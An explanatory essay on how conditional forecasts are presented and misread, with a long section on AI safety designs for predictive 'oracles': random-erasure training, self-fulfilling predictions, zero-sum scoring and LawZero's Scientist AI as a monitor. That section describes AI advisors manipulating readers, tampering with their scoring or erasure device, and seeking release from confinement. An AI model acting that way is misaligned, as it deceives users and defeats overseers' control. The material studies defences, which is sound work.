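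But Rode and Fischbeck measured how visible the predictions were online, not how much people trusted scientists, so their study doesn't show that failed predictions reduce trust. Predictions that didn't mention uncertainty had more search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions and other people in less than half of theirs, so the public probably sees too many of the least careful ones. The failure rate isn't surprising either, because if a prediction of the end of the world had come true, nobody would be around to record it.

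Some of these predictions were also conditional. The press release calls Prince Charles a serial failed forecaster for warning of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act. Judging that warning requires knowing how much action he meant and whether people took it. He probably never specified the action precisely enough for anyone to check. It is fair to criticize him for that, but this is different from saying his forecast failed.

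In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner ran experiments on more than 6,000 Americans to test different ways of presenting Covid-19 projections. Playing down uncertainty could raise support for using the science at first, but later reversals in the projections could weaken this effect or even reduce trust. Emphasising uncertainty could also reduce trust in some contexts, so forecasters can't count on caveats to increase it.

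Outside experiments, people can keep trusting science after well-publicized forecasting misses. In *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 British adults and found that average trust in the relevant sciences had risen during the pandemic, although opinions had also moved further apart. The respondents had lived through the arguments about the projections of 500,000 and 20,000 deaths. Vaccines may have raised trust by more than the projections lowered it, so the survey doesn't show that the misses were harmless.

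*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, a paper on volcanoes, summarises evidence that repeated false alarms can make people less willing to respond to warnings, especially when they take an alert as a yes-or-no prediction. If the same is true of scenarios, a projection that misses because its condition was not met will reduce trust more among people who never heard the condition. Researchers could test this by telling people that a projection had missed, and telling only half of them that its condition had not been met.

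## AI advisors trained on answers nobody reads

The Ebola and Covid-19 projections were hard to judge because people reacted and the conditions failed. Some AI safety researchers have proposed AI advisors that would have the same problem whenever somebody read their answers, because each answer would be a conditional forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it. The researchers accept this because they are more worried about an AI that influences events to make its own predictions come true.

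### The trouble with rewarding accuracy

Researchers use "oracle" to mean an AI that only answers questions. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and predicting a fall would lower prices in the same way. Either prediction would come true, so rewarding the oracle for accuracy doesn't determine which one it should give. It may favour whichever future is easier to predict, which could be a crash.

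Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any prediction above 70% brings the extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other prediction leaves the risk at 90%, so no prediction can be correct. The most accurate prediction is exactly 70%, which is 20 points too low. But 70% is not high enough to get these patients the extra care, so nine in ten of them die.

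It is less clear that real training would produce an AI like this. Developers who train an AI only on past data don't reward it for influencing events, because its answers had no effect on those events. Hudson lists several ways it could happen anyway. For example, the AI might have learned to search for the answer with the best expected score, or competition might favour AIs whose predictions come true for whatever reason. An AI trained on past data might also behave unexpectedly once its answers start to have effects.

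### Random erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove the incentive. They assumed the worst about the AI, that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it from confinement. Their counterfactual oracle, a counterfactually trained advisor, works like this:

1. A user asks about something that a computer can measure later, such as the number of people who fall ill by a certain date.
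2. The advisor produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, which it does rarely, perhaps one time in a hundred.
4. If there is no erasure, the advisor gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the advisor according to how close the answer was.

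An answer that manipulates its readers therefore earns nothing, because the advisor is paid only for answers without readers.

Let a be the answer and Y the outcome, and let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. With squared error as the measure of accuracy, the reward is

R = −I × (Y − a)²

The advisor's expected reward is then

E[R] = −P(erasure) × E[(Y − a)² | erasure]

Writing m for E[Y | erasure], the average outcome in erased cases, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

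E[(Y − a)² | erasure] = Var(Y | erasure) + (m − a)²

Nobody has read the answer in these cases, so changing a can't change Y. The variance and m are therefore fixed, and the advisor can only reduce (m − a)², which is zero when a = m. The best answer is

a = E[Y | answer unread]

The probability of erasure multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but doesn't change the best answer. If the developers also scored answers that people read, the outcome's variance and average would both depend on the answer a. The advisor could then improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

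The erasures have to be random because outbreaks in which nobody happened to read an answer may differ from the rest, just as outbreaks with strict measures do. If officials chose which answers to withhold, they might choose mostly mild outbreaks, and the advisor's answers would be too low for a typical one. Random erasure makes the erased cases typical, so the advisor learns the effect of withholding its answer.

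Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If people saw it, a company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from cases where nobody saw the prediction, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the others. For a company that would make 6 without a prediction, the network should predict 6, but if people see that prediction, the company makes 7.8. The network would have had to predict 10.5 for a prediction that people saw to be correct.

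The design can work without a reward. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a version that predicts the next observation in a series as if it had just received a message that its prediction was erased. Running the same system without that assumption gives a second prediction, and a large gap between the two is a sign that the answer could strongly influence events.

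### "If nobody reads this"

Suppose an epidemic would cause 10,000 cases if nobody read a forecast. A mayor asks a counterfactually trained advisor how many cases there will be, and it answers 10,000. She takes this as a plain prediction and announces it, people take precautions, and 4,000 fall ill. She mistakenly concludes that the advisor was off by 6,000.

If a similar epidemic arrives the next year, the advisor will answer 10,000 again, because it doesn't learn from answers that people read. The mayor might then ask the developers to score it on those answers too, since they make up 99% of the total and keep differing from what happens. This change would bring back the advisor's incentive to steer events, though it would seem an ordinary improvement. Misreading the answers could therefore lead people to remove the feature that makes the advisor safe.

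The fair way to judge the advisor is by its erased answers. Nobody read them, so their condition held, unlike the condition behind Report 9's projection of half a million deaths. But if one answer in a hundred is erased, a mayor who asks ten questions a year will wait about ten years for a single fair test, so she would have to rely on the advisor's record with other users.

When an answer is erased, people still watch the news, see their neighbours fall ill and take precautions, so "if nobody reads this" is also different from "if nobody does anything". The figure of 10,000 already allows for these precautions, whereas the CDC's Ebola projection assumed no change in behaviour. The figure also allows for whatever officials do when they ask a question and get no answer, which might be to prepare for the worst.

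### The cost of withholding answers

If one answer in a hundred is erased, the developers need 10,000 questions to get 100 training examples, and for questions about next year they must wait a year for the outcomes. Erasing answers more often would train the advisor faster but leave more users without an answer. In the mayor's epidemic, withholding a forecast that people would have believed leads to 6,000 more cases.

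Someone who loses an important answer will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, even with a different advisor. If the first advisor expects people to ask a second, its best answer describes a world in which they read the second advisor's answer. Hudson and Treutlein think users would probably ask again anyway, perhaps in different words.

Developers could need fewer erasures if they first trained the advisor on past data and used erased cases only to correct it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) goes further by describing a design in which erasures happen only in the hypothetical world that the AI uses for planning. Users would then get every answer, but without real erasures, nobody could directly check whether the AI is right about what happens when its answers go unread.

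Extremely rare erasures might cause a different problem. An advisor that has to assume its answer was erased may look for the most likely explanation, and Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worry in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that it could suspect a deceptive AI of hacking the random number generator. Suppose the device erases one answer in a million at random, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that somebody has tampered with it to force an erasure. Given an erasure, tampering is then about ten times as likely as a random erasure, so the advisor would describe a world in which somebody had tampered with the device.

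### Other advisors that people still read

Erasing one advisor's answer makes little difference if people can read another's. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what prices will be if nobody reads its own answer but people do read the other's.

In the mayor's epidemic, if advisor A's answer is erased, people react to advisor B's answer, b, and there are 10,000 − 0.6b cases. That number is A's best answer. B's best answer is likewise 10,000 − 0.6a, where a is A's answer. Both conditions hold only if each advisor answers 6,250, the fixed point. Erasure was supposed to prevent this answer, but both advisors give it, although neither has been rewarded for an answer that anyone read. A mayor who remembers to add "if nobody reads this" will think that there would be 6,250 cases without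 any forecast, when there would be 10,000.

The two companies could share one random device that erases both answers at once. That would fix this example, but competitors would have to cooperate and know about every other advisor people consult. Hubinger and colleagues think a predictor probably has to assume a world without any powerful AIs, because its answers can also have indirect effects through other AI systems.

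Nobody knows how to train an advisor to predict what would happen if no other AI existed, because developers can't remove every other AI and observe the result, as they can when they erase an answer. The answers would also be less useful. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a world without AI might still produce useful safety research, but not good policies for delaying dangerous AI.

### Questions that depend on the answer

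Some questions make little sense if nobody reads the answer. If a doctor asks whether a new treatment will work, Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the advisor can learn to answer only if somebody also tries the treatment in the cases where the answer is erased. A government that asks for a plan has the same difficulty, because people can't carry out a plan they haven't read.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects more generally that anyone who reads the answer knows the condition "assuming I never learn this answer" is false. If the outcome depends on what that person believes, the answer describes a situation they are not in.

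Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. With no answer, the chance of success is 40%, so a counterfactually trained advisor would answer 40%. In his model, announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%, so the founder has learned what her chances were before she asked.

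Heitzig is right if the goal is to predict what will happen now. But for some decisions, such as whether to warn the public about an epidemic, it is better to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

### What the advisor might learn instead

The derivation shows which answer earns the most reward, but an AI that performs well in training may not have learned to care only about that reward. For example, it might also favour answers that make later questions easier. Since people read 99% of its answers, it would have plenty of chances to influence its readers.

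Random erasure offers some protection. The advisor can't tell in advance which answers will be erased, so any answer it distorts to influence readers might be scored and lose points for inaccuracy. Training should therefore discourage such distortion, but only slowly if erasures are rare, and hardly at all if the distortion is small.

Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid part of the problem by assuming that the advisor maximizes only the reward for its current question. They also need the automatic scoring system to be secure, because otherwise the advisor could get a higher reward by tampering with its score than by answering well. Hudson and Treutlein think many training methods may by default produce an advisor that considers each question in isolation, but they aren't sure and don't know how to make this more likely. They conclude that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones,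 but that nobody knows how to build the safest versions.

### Designs for answers that people read

Other designs are meant to make answers safe even though people read them. The table shows what each would do in the mayor's epidemic, where a forecast of p cases leads to 10,000 − 0.6p cases.

| Design | Answer | Cases after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactually trained advisor | 10,000 | 4,000 |
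| Low-bandwidth advisor, whole thousands only | 6,000 | 6,400 |
| Forecast that accounts for its own effect | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| Range that accounts for its own effect | 4,000 to 10,000 | Between 4,000 and 7,600 |

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is a low-bandwidth advisor, which can choose only from a short list of answers, such as yes and no. This leaves little room for a manipulative message. The list has to stay short, and splitting a longer answer between advisors doesn't remove that limit. Even if five bits of information are safe, two advisors that each supply five bits of the same answer can together produce any of 1,024 messages, some of which might be dangerous.

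A low-bandwidth advisor can answer some questions that make no sense for a counterfactual one. For example, people could ask it which research project is most promising, fund its choice and another project chosen at random, and reward the advisor for how much better its choice does. But its reward depends on what happens after people read the answer, so it can gain from self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which hearing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

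A forecast that accounts for its own effect is the easiest to read, because it has no hidden condition. But there may be several such forecasts. In Heitzig's startup example, 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced, so an advisor that picks one is also setting the founder's chances. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these forecasts, called fixed points, from the predictions with the highest expected score. The two often differ. In the intensive care unit example, the best-scoring prediction is 70% and there is no fixed point.

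Heitzig proposes that the advisor give a range or set of answers, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. The advisor must report the smallest set that contains both the outcome that would follow if it gave no answer and the outcome that would follow whichever part of the set people believed. For the epidemic, this gives a range of 4,000 to 10,000, assuming that people react to a range as they would to some number inside it.

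A version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer puts the founder's chance of success between 10% and 90%, which is accurate but may be too wide to help. The smallest set of answers leaves out 80% and 90%, because a founder who starts from 40% would never reach them by repeatedly asking and updating.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson proposes asking for a separate forecast for each action the reader might take. "If you give extra care" is a more useful condition than "if nobody reads this", because the reader can make it true.

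A single predictor can still gain by lying, because only the forecast for the chosen action is scored. In the intensive care unit, the 90% risk of death without extra care is easier to predict than the 20% risk with it, because the outcomes vary less. The predictor could report 90% without extra care and 95% with it. The doctors would then withhold the care, nine in ten patients would die, and the predictor would score well. Nobody would discover that the 95% was a lie. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single predictor and the reader always takes the action that looks best.

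Hudson proposes asking two predictors and giving each its own accuracy score minus the other's. If both are honest, both get zero whatever the doctors do, so neither gains from steering them towards a more predictable outcome. The doctors also use the more favourable of the two forecasts for each action. If one predictor reports a 95% risk with extra care and the other reports the true 20%, the doctors give the care and can check both forecasts against the result. With squared error, the dishonest predictor loses about 0.56 points on average and the honest one gains the same amount. Exaggerating an action's benefits doesn't help a predictor either, because the doctors would choose that action and the results would expose the exaggeration.

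Hudson proved that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind work. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and developers would have to build in the competition deliberately.

The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence what they order there. Long lists are manageable because the reader can keep comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

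Hudson tested the method in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated decision maker. To make manipulation as likely as possible, the training directly rewarded the models for the effect of their forecasts on the decision. Models trained without zero-sum scoring became the most accurate about the chosen action. Their predictions for the other actions improved at first but then got much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, the decision maker's results and the accuracy for all actions kept improving.

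In another experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. Hudson suspects that small disagreements helped because the more accurate prediction scored better if the decision maker chose the action on which the two predictions differed.

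The proofs assume that every predictor has the true probabilities, which real predictors don't, and two copies of one model may make the same mistake. If both wrongly predict that extra care won't help, both score zero, and neither has an incentive to correct the other. Hudson's experiments included some disagreement between predictors, but they used a toy environment with eight actions, which is far simpler than a hospital.

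### Scientist AI

The largest current effort to build an AI that predicts without steering is Scientist AI, led by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. He founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropists. By September 2026, LawZero had also received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026).

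*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory behind a proposed predictor, which would be trained to approximate the probabilities that a perfectly consistent reasoner would reach from a fixed set of data. The data would distinguish facts from things people have said, so "The Earth is flat" would be recorded as somebody's claim, and the predictor would have to work out separately whether it is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the people who wrote its training data and taking on their goals.

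Scientist AI relies on a training rule instead of erasing answers. The developers must not use the consequences of the predictor's answers to train it or to choose between versions of it. They can include what happened after an answer in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations. Like erasure, this is meant to keep the predictor from gaining anything by changing the world.

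The answers would have a different meaning, though. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing an answer as an action whose effects the predictor can forecast. The system could therefore estimate that announcing 10,000 cases would lead to 4,000. Before releasing an answer q, it should check that

q = Q(Y | do(release q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is the fixed-point condition, so the mayor would get 6,250, a plain prediction that she can take at face value. She could separately ask what would happen if the system released nothing.

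If there are several fixed points, ordinary program code outside the predictor chooses between them by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, the code can choose the answer that comes closest to being one. The choice is then visible but still has to be made, and Heitzig offers his rule as a way to make it without discretion.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

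P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, before training has made any of them more likely. C is the most that training could multiply that share. In an invented example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. The theorem doesn't establish either claim.

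Bengio and colleagues also list what the system for separating facts from claims must do, but don't supply a working method. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave several interacting predictors to future work, so it doesn't yet address two companies whose advisors react to each other.

### Whether anyone uses such an advisor

As of December 2026, no counterfactually trained advisor is known to be in use. The experiments with erasure and zero-sum scoring used small neural networks in invented worlds, so they reveal little about how a large language model would respond to the same training. Bengio and colleagues suggest that retraining an existing language model with their method could provide evidence about its safety and accuracy, though they don't plan to build their predictor from one.

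LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026. Scientist AI would first be used to monitor other AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block any action too likely to cause harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to install a software patch.

These estimates would also be conditional forecasts, since they concern what would happen if the action went ahead. When Scientist AI blocks an action, nobody learns whether the estimate was right. After a year without disasters, some users will think that the system prevented them and others that it blocked harmless actions. Letting through a few blocked actions at random would help show who is right, much as erasure does for an advisor, but people could only risk this with actions whose worst outcome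 they could accept.

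## How to present conditional forecasts, including those of an AI advisor

Forecasters have several ways to help readers remember that a forecast is conditional, but little evidence about which work. The table lists six remedies, the misreading each one targets, and the study that comes closest to testing it with actual readers.

| Remedy | Misreading it targets | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the headline sentence | Dropping the condition | None known |
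| Figures with and without the condition | Dropping the condition, fatalism | None known |
| Several scenarios at once | Taking one scenario for the likely one | Charts of several models |
| A probability for each condition | Taking one scenario for the likely one | Charts with probabilities of inflation |
| Neutral names | Taking one scenario for the likely one | None known |
| A notice when the condition has failed | Taking the forecast for a broken promise or a failed prediction | Updated forecasts after a miss |

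Central banks have adopted some of these remedies before they have been tested. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), found that about 45% of the 25 central banks it examined published alternative scenarios in 2025, compared with about 25% before the pandemic. *Current Issues in Forward Guidance* (Adrian, 2026), an IMF note, recommends tying interest-rate guidance to specific scenarios. In November, a deputy governor of the Bank of Canada devoted a speech to the subject, *Setting the scenario* (Gravelle, 2026).

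### The condition and a second figure

The simplest remedy is to put the condition in the same sentence as the number. The Bank of Canada's *Assumptions for the outlook scenarios* (2025) explains that in April 2025 the bank published two scenarios for US trade policy in place of its usual projection. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada sees year-long recession in all-out trade war* (2025) described the worse scenario, but its last four words stated the condition. Someone who read only the headline would still know that the recession depended on a trade war.

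Using "would" instead of "will" may also help. Unlike "10,000 people will fall ill", "10,000 people would fall ill" sounds unfinished without an "if", so a reader who sees only that part of the sentence might wonder what is missing. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers notice the difference.

A condition short enough for a headline may be inaccurate. For example, "if nobody acts" poorly summarizes a projection that also assumes people won't become more careful on their own. Even stating the condition explicitly may not be enough. According to the BIS article, the public often mistakes interest-rate guidance for an unconditional commitment, even when the central bank explicitly ties it to the economy. The article cites the Australian experience, not a survey of the public, as evidence.

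A conditional forecast is harder to misread when it comes with a second figure for what happens if the condition fails. Someone who hears "10,000 cases without precautions, 4,000 with them" and forgets the conditions has two numbers that contradict each other. The pair also gives a fatalistic reader a reason to take precautions. Both figures should appear together, because people can otherwise mistake the second for a correction. People made that mistake with Neil Ferguson's figures of 500,000 and 20,000 deaths, which made the news nine days apart.

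In an example from the BIS article, a rise in demand would push up inflation by two percentage points if nothing else changed, but the central bank would raise its interest rate, which would halve the effect on inflation. If the bank publishes only the smaller figure, people may ask why it needs to raise rates at all. If it publishes only the larger one, they may think it is willing to let inflation rise. The article suggests publishing the scenario both with and without the rate increase.

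The drawback is that the second figure is also a conditional forecast, and it can be less accurate than the first. Ferguson's estimate of 20,000 deaths depended on an unstated assumption about care homes and was much too low. A forecaster who has a good model of the disease but little idea how people will respond should say so instead of inventing a second number.

### Several scenarios and their names

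Publishing several scenarios is meant to keep readers from taking any one of them as the forecast. This was fairly unusual early in the pandemic. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 48 graphics with forecasts and found that 14 compared several models or scenarios and 29 showed a range around a forecast.

*Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which 2,549 people in California and New York rated the risk from Covid-19 on a seven-point scale before and after viewing one of 34 charts of deaths. In the first experiment, a chart with six models' forecasts raised the average rating by no more than a chart of past deaths with no forecast, and charts with a 50% interval changed ratings least. In the second, a chart with six models' forecasts raised the average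 rating by about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 for the other kinds of chart.

Putting several forecasts on one chart can therefore make people more worried, but the experiments don't show that it makes them better informed. Padilla and colleagues point out that their questions about risk had no correct answers. One of their charts combined 35 models that made different assumptions about measures against the virus. The captions were deliberately kept to 6 to 14 words, so readers saw many conditional forecasts with hardly any explanation of the conditions.

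Separate lines help people see how much forecasts differ. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, showed 480 people charts of global temperature from up to 22 climate models. Some charts had a line for each model, and others had a middle line with a shaded band around it. People who saw the separate lines were better at recognising how the forecasts were distributed. The bands made people more likely to assume that the forecasts clustered around the middle, and to see a narrower range of outcomes as plausible.

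In a second experiment with 900 people, Zou and colleagues varied the thickness or opacity of the lines, as a designer might to show that some models deserve more weight. People could still recognise the distribution, although faint lines made the range look narrower. But the lines on each chart came from different models of the same emissions scenario, so a participant could understand the spread without knowing that the whole chart assumed very high emissions.

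The main objection to publishing several scenarios is that people will pick one anyway. One expert told Zou and colleagues that people short of time tend to look at just one scenario. In April 2026, the Bank of England replaced its forecast with Scenarios A, B and C. It gave no probabilities, but its governor said he put more weight on B. By July the Bank was publishing a central projection again, alongside its scenarios.

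Forecasters also have to choose which scenarios to publish. According to the BIS article, central banks rarely publish more than one or two at a time, which can draw attention away from other, equally important risks. Mild scenarios are more likely to come true but add little to the main forecast, while severe ones are more informative but may seem too unlikely to matter.

Names like "Scenario A" avoid the trouble that "business as usual" caused for RCP8.5, but they contain no information about the scenario, so somebody soon adds a description. On the day the Bank of England published its scenarios, Reuters (2026) listed the first as "Scenario A – least inflationary". This was helpful, but it described the result and not the condition, which was that energy prices would follow the path investors expected and households would cut their spending sharply.

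Forecasters would do better to give a conditional forecast a short name that states the condition, such as "no new measures". A journalist who shortens the rest of the sentence will then probably keep the condition. The names of the new climate scenarios similarly describe emissions. The effect on journalists is a guess, though, because no experiment seems to have compared names.

### Probabilities and fan charts

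Readers who mistake an extreme scenario for the likely one need to be told how probable its condition is. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people understand probabilities in economic forecasts. In the first part of the study, 300 members of the British public and 75 experts looked at inflation forecasts in several formats. These included a point forecast, which is a single line with no range, and a fan chart, which surrounds the line with shaded bands that have a 70% and a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

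About four-fifths of the public could find the most likely value in every format. But when the chart showed only a point forecast, half of them thought it showed little uncertainty, although the line contained no information about uncertainty. Asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range, more than three-quarters gave a probability that they could not have got from the chart. Nearly all the experts recognised that the chart didn't provide one. With a fan chart, about half the public gave the right answer.

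Most of these participants made up probabilities that the experts had not given them, which is what Stephen Schneider had feared in the dispute over climate scenarios.

A fan chart, however, shows the probability of an outcome but not of a condition. Readers can understand an accurate chart and still not know that the whole forecast assumes no change in government policy. McMahon and colleagues have designed a question that would test this. It asks people to tick what a chart is meant to convey when it shows a baseline and a scenario that depends on some event. The options include that the scenario's outcomes will definitely occur if the event happens, that they are most likely to occur, and that the baseline could still occur. The question is in the paper's appendix, but the July 2026 version reports no results for it and leaves scenarios to future research.

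Many forecasters would object that they have no sound basis for putting a probability on a war or a change of government. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, propose a partial solution for central banks, which often have a general forecast with probabilities and separate scenarios without them. Their method weights the scenarios so that together they are consistent with the general forecast.

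In a simplified example, average inflation is 2% in one scenario and 4% in another, and the general forecast expects 2.5%. Weighting the scenarios at 75% and 25% matches the general forecast, because 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. The actual method uses whole distributions, not just averages.

Anyone with the same inputs can reproduce these weights, which makes them less arbitrary than a forecaster's hunch. But they are only as reliable as the general forecast. If that forecast is based on decades without a major trade war, it is a poor guide to how likely one is now. The weights also depend on which scenarios the bank chose.

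The same projection may need two versions. The version for the minister who decides whether the condition will hold would leave out probabilities, while the version for hospitals that have to plan around her decision would include them.

### Do caveats weaken a warning?

Forecasters who want people to act have a reason to leave out caveats. The Reserve Bank of Australia kept its guidance simple because it feared that caveats would make the message less clear, and a laboratory experiment gives that fear some support. Rholes and Petersen (2020) had participants forecast inflation in a simulated economy that responded to their expectations. When the central bank added a range of uncertainty to its projection, participants made larger errors and found its projections less credible.

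In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues looked at what happens after a forecast turns out wrong. They collected 1,600 sets of responses from a representative British sample. Participants saw 12 years of invented inflation figures and forecast inflation for the next three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, as either a point forecast or a fan chart, and could revise their own. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which the bank had got wrong, and then saw the bank's updated forecast.

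| Stage | Participants within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast for the last year |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After the bank's miss | 65% |
| After the updated forecast | 84% |

At first, participants who saw a fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those who saw a point forecast. After a large miss, in which inflation rose away from the bank's forecast, they were about 0.25 points closer. Admitting uncertainty therefore helped the bank after the miss much more than it had hurt it at first. The benefit was no longer statistically significant once participants had seen the updated forecast.

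These results are a reasonable argument against the Australian bank's decision, and against Ben Bernanke's advice to the Bank of England to drop its fan charts. But the participants had to look at the chart and were paid for accurate forecasts. Bernanke had noted that the media rarely showed fan charts, and a chart can't protect a bank's reputation with people who never see it. The public also rated fan charts harder to understand than point forecasts (4.1 versus 4.9 out of 7 for ease).

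A condition such as "if nobody acts" might also affect people differently from a range. A range is a sign that the forecaster may be wrong, which is a reason to pay less attention. The condition means that the outcome depends on what people do, which could make a warning more persuasive but could also lead them to assume that somebody else will act. No experiment seems to have compared the same warning with and without its condition, although a health agency could easily do so before the next epidemic.

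### Saying that a condition has failed

When a condition fails, the forecaster can attach a notice to the projection, such as "This projection assumed that schools would stay open. They closed on 3 May, so it no longer describes what we expect." Such a notice can help readers see that a lower death toll doesn't mean the prediction failed, and help borrowers see that a projected date for a change in interest rates no longer applies.

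In the British experiment, the bank's updated forecast won back most of the participants it had lost. The update didn't explain the miss, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped. How a forecaster announces that a condition has failed probably matters, because people who never heard the condition may mistake the announcement for a retraction, as they could with the CDC's Ebola projections. The announcement should therefore repeat the condition before saying that it has failed.

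Forecasters may use such notices as excuses. To prevent this, they should publish with the forecast a rule for deciding when a condition has failed, and issue the notice as soon as one fails rather than waiting until the numbers look bad. A notice will also reach fewer people than the original headline. Putting it on the original chart would at least reach people who return to the chart or share it later.

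### A full answer for the mayor

Nobody seems to have tested how people read the answers of a counterfactually trained advisor. Recommendations for presenting them therefore have to rely on experience with human forecasters or on the way the advisor works. In the example of the mayor, the advisor's whole answer is "10,000 cases". A fuller version might be:

> If nobody reads or acts on this forecast, about 10,000 people in the town will fall ill by 31 March. This figure already allows for the precautions people would take anyway. It is not a forecast of what will happen now that you have read it. If you announce the figure and people take more care, fewer may fall ill. You can find out how many by asking again after the announcement.

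The first sentence puts the condition before the number, as a careful headline would. It says "acts on", though strictly the condition is only that nobody reads the answer, because "acts on" makes it clearer why reading matters. If the mayor reads the answer, tells nobody and does nothing differently, the number of cases will be the same. The second sentence is there because people could easily take "nobody acts on this forecast" to mean "nobody takes precautions".

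The third sentence serves as a notice that the condition has failed. A human forecaster might issue such a notice weeks later, but this advisor's forecast is conditional on nobody reading the answer. The condition fails as soon as somebody reads it, so the notice belongs in the answer. A probability for the condition would be useless for the same reason. There may be a 1% chance beforehand that nobody will read the answer, but that chance is zero by the time the mayor is reading it.

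The follow-up question works because the developers score the advisor on cases where its answer is erased before anyone reads it. The second answer, like the first, is a forecast for the case where nobody reads that answer, but by then the town has heard the first one. If the second answer is erased, people react only to the announcement of 10,000, and 4,000 fall ill, so the most accurate second answer is 4,000. The mayor can compare the two figures and estimate that the announcement prevents 6,000 cases.

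The second answer should remain correct if she uses it only to order hospital beds. But if she announces it and people believe the newer figure, they will relax, and by the formula for this epidemic 7,600 will fall ill. She should ask the second question only if she received an answer to the first, because the design does not allow asking again after an erasure.

This use of follow-up questions is an inference from the reward rule, and nobody has tried it. The advisor would need to know what the mayor had announced and to be trained on erased answers to similar follow-up questions. If such answers are rare, the 4,000 figure could be much less reliable than the 10,000 figure.

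The mayor would also benefit from a range. The British experiments suggest that without one, many people would think 10,000 is nearly certain, though applying results on fan charts to this case is a modest extrapolation. The advisor's reward makes it give only an average, but developers could work out a range from its errors on past answers that nobody read. They shouldn't use answers that people read, because those errors would also include the effects of people's reactions.

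### The model, the interface or a person

The advisor is a poor choice for writing the explanation. Its reward depends on the number, so training gives it no reason to explain the number well. A paragraph would also give it far more room for a manipulative message than a single number does.

The interface, the software that passes the answer to the user, is better placed to explain the condition. The condition is always the same, so people can write the explanation once and check it carefully. The software can also track which answers it has erased, and could keep a public record of how accurate they were. When a user complains that a forecast was wrong, the software could display a note that somebody had read that forecast, and show the record instead. This might discourage the mayor from asking developers to score the advisor on answers that people read.

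FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial AI forecasting service that returns two figures for every conditional question, one for a world where the condition holds and one for a world where it doesn't. Headings identify each figure's condition, so the condition stays with the number when a user copies the whole table. For conditions that users control, such as how much money to give a project, the service has a separate function that forecasts the effect of each choice. This maintains the distinction between observing a condition and bringing it about. However, the source is the company's own documentation, and it gives no evidence that customers read the figures correctly.

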